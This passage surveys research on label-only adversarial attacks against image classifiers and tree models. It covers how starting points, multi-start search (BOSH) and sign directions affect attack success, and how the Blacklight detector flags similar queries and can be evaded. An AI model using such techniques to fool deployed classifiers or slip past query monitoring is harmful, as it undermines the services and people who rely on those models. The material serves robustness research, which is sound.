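Starting from a misclassified input and then reducing its difference from the original works in all three cases. For text, the closest image methods are those that decide which pixels to restore, such as Pointwise and SparseEvo, because they only choose between each pixel's original value and its new one.

Binary search and direction estimates need inputs that the attacker can change gradually. They work on point clouds once the attacker has a sensible way to match or blend the shapes. The model's score doesn't have to be continuous. With decision trees that take numerical inputs, the attacker can still change the input gradually and measure where the label changes. With text, the attacker can compute similarity in meaning without querying the model, but that similarity gives no information about where the boundary lies.

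## How far the starting point decides the result

The starting point can affect whether an attack gets going, how soon it meets a given perturbation limit, and how small the perturbation is once the attack stops improving. Targeted attacks that use sign directions often produce no result from a bad starting point. The effect on the final perturbation seems modest for neural networks but can be large for decision trees.

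### Getting started, and getting there sooner

Yuan and colleagues built a random-block version of GuidedRay to test Ray Search, and its results also help to show how much the starting point matters. The table gives targeted success rates in percent on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03.

| Start | Search | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | Ray Search | 5.2 | 14.1 | 32.3 | 38.9 |
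| GuidedRay | Random blocks | 5.5 | 14.9 | 51.3 | 69.5 |
| GuidedRay | Ray Search | 14.4 | 31.3 | 69.5 | 81.0 |

At 1,000 queries, the start and the search matter about equally. Replacing RayS's start with GuidedRay's adds 17 points, and replacing random blocks with Ray Search adds 16. By 5,000 queries, the better start adds 42 points, while the better search adds less than 12.

The advantage of a better start grows with more queries here, because many RayS runs never find a usable starting direction. Even with 10,000 queries, RayS found one in only 41.6% of runs, so its 38.9% success rate was already close to the highest it could reach. In untargeted attacks, the advantage usually shrinks with more queries because refinement makes up for a poor start.

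RayS did about as well as GuidedRay once a run had found a direction. Dividing each method's success rate by the share of its runs that found a direction gives 94% for RayS and 89% for GuidedRay, and the median successful attack took about 1,300 queries with either. Nearly all of GuidedRay's gain on CIFAR-10 seems to come from finding a direction in more runs. The comparison probably favors RayS a little, since the pictures on which it finds a direction are likely to be the easier ones.

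On CIFAR-100, the number of queries needed to find a direction matters too. The reported averages imply that successful searches took about 2,400 queries with RayS and 960 with GuidedRay, so RayS had less of a 5,000-query budget left for refinement. About 22% of RayS's starts led to success, compared with 74% for GuidedRay.

The random-block results show that GuidedRay's start is useful even without Ray Search, but not which part of the start helps. The CIFAR-100 test in which RayS began with one direction from the target-class image suggests that trying many varied directions matters more than having the image. Yuan and colleagues didn't run that test on CIFAR-10. They also didn't try RayS's start with random blocks, so it's unclear whether the gains from the two improvements are additive.

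A good sign direction doesn't guarantee better results than attacks that don't use signs. With random blocks, GuidedRay only tied with Bounce, at 69.5% after 5,000 queries. Bounce starts from the reference image itself, so it always has a starting point.

GuidedRay's full version needed fewer queries than the other attacks. It reached a 20% success rate on CIFAR-10 after 640 queries, while the next fastest attack, RayS, took 1,329. On ImageNet it took 641 queries, compared with 1,557 for HopSkipJumpAttack. These figures are for whole attacks, so they reflect differences in refinement as well as in starting points.

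*Copy and Paste*, by Brunner, Diehl and Knoll, suggests that attacks starting from an image should use one that is close to the original and differs from it in only a small region. The simplest way to find a close image is to search a large collection for the nearest one of the target class, which takes no queries until the attacker checks its label.

A small region also makes refinement easier. A 299 by 299 picture has 268,203 values, but if the starting point changes only a tenth of the picture, the attack can limit its search to about 27,000 of them. The flat-boundary formula then gives a direction estimate about three times as accurate for the same number of labels, if most of the shortest path to the boundary lies within that region.

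### How small the perturbation finally gets

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on the same image to see whether the starting point affects the final perturbation. The runs ended in two different minima at similar distances from the original, so they claim that the attack is very stable against the choice of starting point.

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *BOSH*, reached a different conclusion after running Sign-OPT from about 400 random directions on one MNIST image. On a neural network, the final ℓ2 distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55. On a gradient-boosted tree model, they ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5, so the worst run ended about three times as far from the original image as the best.

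For neural networks, the two results are closer than they seem. The largest distance in the *BOSH* test is only 14% above the smallest, which Brendel and colleagues might well have called similar. They also did far fewer runs, and the range between the best and worst run tends to grow with the number of runs. If the distances in *BOSH* were normally distributed, the range across ten runs would be about half the range across 400, or roughly 7% of the distance.

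The attacks and query budgets differed too. The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million queries on average to converge against an ImageNet network, while Sign-OPT used about 25,000 against the MNIST network. Some of the spread in Sign-OPT's results may come from runs that had not quite finished. Both attacks also draw random steps throughout, so two runs from the same start can end in different places. Neither paper reports a test with the start held fixed, which would be needed to separate the effect of the start from that of the random steps.

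These differences can't easily explain a threefold range, so for the trees the main cause is probably the model itself. Decision trees divide the input space into boxes, and the adversarial region is made up of many of them. Each of these boxes has its own nearest point to the original, and a local search can get stuck there even if another box is much closer. Xiao and colleagues plotted slices through both models and found many more local minima in the trees.

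Both experiments were untargeted, so they provide little evidence about the bad local minima that Chen and colleagues suspected in targeted attacks. Liu and colleagues changed only the starting point of a targeted attack on point clouds, and the final mean distance ranged from 0.81 to 1.84. The starting point can therefore affect the final result of a targeted attack, though this evidence comes from a different kind of input.

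### Trying many starts at once

One remedy for a bad start is to run the attack from several starts and keep the best result, but this multiplies the number of queries. BOSH limits this increase by dropping weak runs early and choosing new starts based on earlier results.

The method begins with a pool of random directions, usually 30, and runs the underlying attack on each for a fixed number of steps. It then compares their ray distances and discards the worst directions. This is called successive halving because the standard version discards half the pool each time. The surviving runs continue, with more steps between one cut and the next. Cutting too early can discard a run that would have ended well, while cutting too late wastes queries on poor runs.

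BOSH also adds new directions to the pool using Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of past results to decide what to try next. It divides all the directions recorded so far into the best 20% and the remaining 80%, then estimates how densely each group covers the space of directions. If these densities are $p_{\text{best}}$ and $p_{\text{rest}}$, the expected improvement from trying a new direction $\theta$ is proportional to

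$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8\,\dfrac{p_{\text{rest}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{best}}(\theta)}}$$

A direction scores 1 if the two densities are equal there, and 2.5 if the best group is four times as dense. BOSH draws 100 candidates from $p_{\text{best}}$ and keeps one based on the ratio $p_{\text{best}}/p_{\text{rest}}$. In the main text, Xiao and colleagues write that they keep the candidate with the lowest ratio, but their proof requires the highest, so "lowest" is probably a mistake.

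Choosing a candidate takes no queries, because the attacker already has the recorded distances. The density estimates are unlikely to be accurate in hundreds of dimensions, but drawing from $p_{\text{best}}$ amounts to adding noise to a good recorded direction, so the method mostly restarts the search near directions that already work. In the experiments, the best final direction usually came from these later additions rather than from the original pool.

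The table shows results for untargeted attacks on 100 MNIST images, all with Sign-OPT as the underlying attack.

| Method | Initial directions | Mean ℓ2 distance | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 1 | 1.07 | 25,456 |
| Separate runs | 30 | 0.98 | 771,283 |
| Separate runs | 100 | 0.91 | 2,567,382 |
| Successive halving only | 30 | 0.99 | 161,183 |
| BOSH | 30 | 0.91 | 252,014 |
| BOSH | 100 | 0.87 | 829,865 |

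Successive halving saves most of the queries, and the added directions account for most of the improvement in distance. With 30 initial directions, BOSH matches the best of 100 separate runs while using a tenth of the queries. Using more than 30 helps little.

Compared with a single run, BOSH reduces the mean distance by 15% but needs ten times as many queries. At the Clarifai price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted, the cost per image would rise from about $55 to $600. The extra queries may be worthwhile for someone measuring a model's robustness, but the total far exceeds the 500 to 5,000 queries allowed in recent attack comparisons.

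BOSH also reduced Sign-OPT's mean distance from 0.14 to 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.43 to 1.18 on ImageNet. It helped the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack less, reducing its mean distance on MNIST from 0.96 to 0.91. The attack's results also depended less on the starting point, perhaps because it can move on both sides of the boundary.

On tree models, BOSH reduced Opt's mean distance from 0.169 to 0.103 on HIGGS and from 0.952 to 0.722 on MNIST. The MNIST gain is less certain because Cheng and colleagues had reported 0.551 for Opt alone, apparently on the same model. The HIGGS result is better evidence that multiple starts help on trees, because its baseline is close to their figure of 0.170.

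### When few adversarial examples are within the limit

However good the start, an attack with perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ can succeed only if

$$\min_{\theta}\, g(\theta) \leq \varepsilon$$

The distance to the nearest adversarial example depends on the model and the picture, so a better start can help the attacker find that example but can't bring it any closer. An attack restricted to sign directions has a stricter condition for success, because the nearest example may not lie along any of those directions.

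Some training methods are meant to keep adversarial examples further from the original pictures. Adversarial training trains the network on perturbed pictures with their correct labels. TRADES, a related method, penalises the network if a small perturbation changes its output much. Yuan and colleagues ran targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 networks trained in these ways, with the same ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 as before. The table gives success rates in percent after 500 and 5,000 queries.

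| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 3.5 / 51.8 | 0.9 / 1.2 | 1.1 / 1.3 |
| Bounce | 3.7 / 69.5 | 1.0 / 1.3 | 1.0 / 1.3 |
| GuidedRay | 14.4 / 81.0 | 1.9 / 5.7 | 3.1 / 5.7 |

GuidedRay still does best, but it fails on more than 94% of pictures, probably because few pictures have an example of the chosen class within the limit. Its success rate was still rising at 5,000 queries, however, so it had probably not found every such example. Yuan and colleagues also don't report how often it found a starting direction on these networks, so some runs may have failed before refinement began.

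A low success rate can therefore result from a weak attack or a strong model. *RayS* (2020) recommends its own label-only attack as a check for "falsely robust" models, whose defences stop some attacks without removing the adversarial examples. To find out how many of the remaining 94% really cannot be attacked successfully, researchers would need to run strong white-box attacks on the same pictures and targets.

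### How a service can notice the search

Besides limiting or charging for queries, a service can check them for signs of an attack. An attacker refining a perturbation constantly submits almost identical pictures, which unrelated users rarely do. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses this difference to detect attacks.

Blacklight first rounds pixel values to steps of 50 on the 0–255 scale, which removes most tiny changes. It then lists the values in a row and slides a window along them. The window is 20 values wide for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. For each window, Blacklight computes a hash, a number that changes completely if any value in the window changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 windows, and Blacklight keeps the 50 top-ranked hashes as the picture's fingerprint. A secret value in the calculation prevents attackers from working out the fingerprint.

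If more than 25 of these hashes match those of an earlier picture, Blacklight flags the new one. It compares queries from all accounts, so switching accounts doesn't hide the similarity.

The binary search at the start of HopSkipJumpAttack is enough to trigger detection. If the reference image and the original differ by an average of 60 out of 255 steps per pixel value, the sixth blend differs from the closest earlier one by only about one step. About 2% of the rounded values then change, and roughly two thirds of the 20-value windows stay the same, compared with just under half for the fifth blend. This rough calculation agrees with the published CIFAR-10 average of six queries before detection.

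Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks, three of which use only labels. It detected every run of each attack before the run succeeded. The table gives the share of queries Blacklight flagged for the three label-only attacks, with the average number of queries before the first detection in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues | 98.4% (2) | 95.2% (6) |
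| Boundary Attack | 68.8% (28) | 94.9% (48) |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 96.4% (6) | 98.3% (7) |

When Blacklight refused to answer the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Even the Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10 failed, although almost a third of its queries went unflagged. The unflagged queries were the ones least like earlier queries, whereas refinement depends on comparing very similar pictures.

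Stateful Detection, an earlier defence, flagged less than 2% of the queries on CIFAR-10. It cleared its records after each detection, on the assumption that banning the account would end the attack. Attackers who continued from other accounts still succeeded in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the attack.

A starting point that greatly shortens the attack would give a detector fewer queries to examine. When Li and colleagues simulated attacks that finished within 10 queries, Blacklight detected 91% of HopSkipJumpAttack runs and 48% of Boundary Attack runs. Detection also fell to 40% for both attacks when the permitted perturbation on CIFAR-10 was four times as large. Lowering the matching threshold from 25 hashes to 15 raised detection of Boundary Attack to 95% but left HopSkipJumpAttack at 40%, and increased the false alarm rate from 0.0% to 0.74%.

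Those false alarm rates come from test sets of mostly unrelated pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that harmless queries can also be similar, such as successive stills from a security camera, and a similarity detector may flag them as an attack. That paper and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) report attacks that evaded Blacklight.
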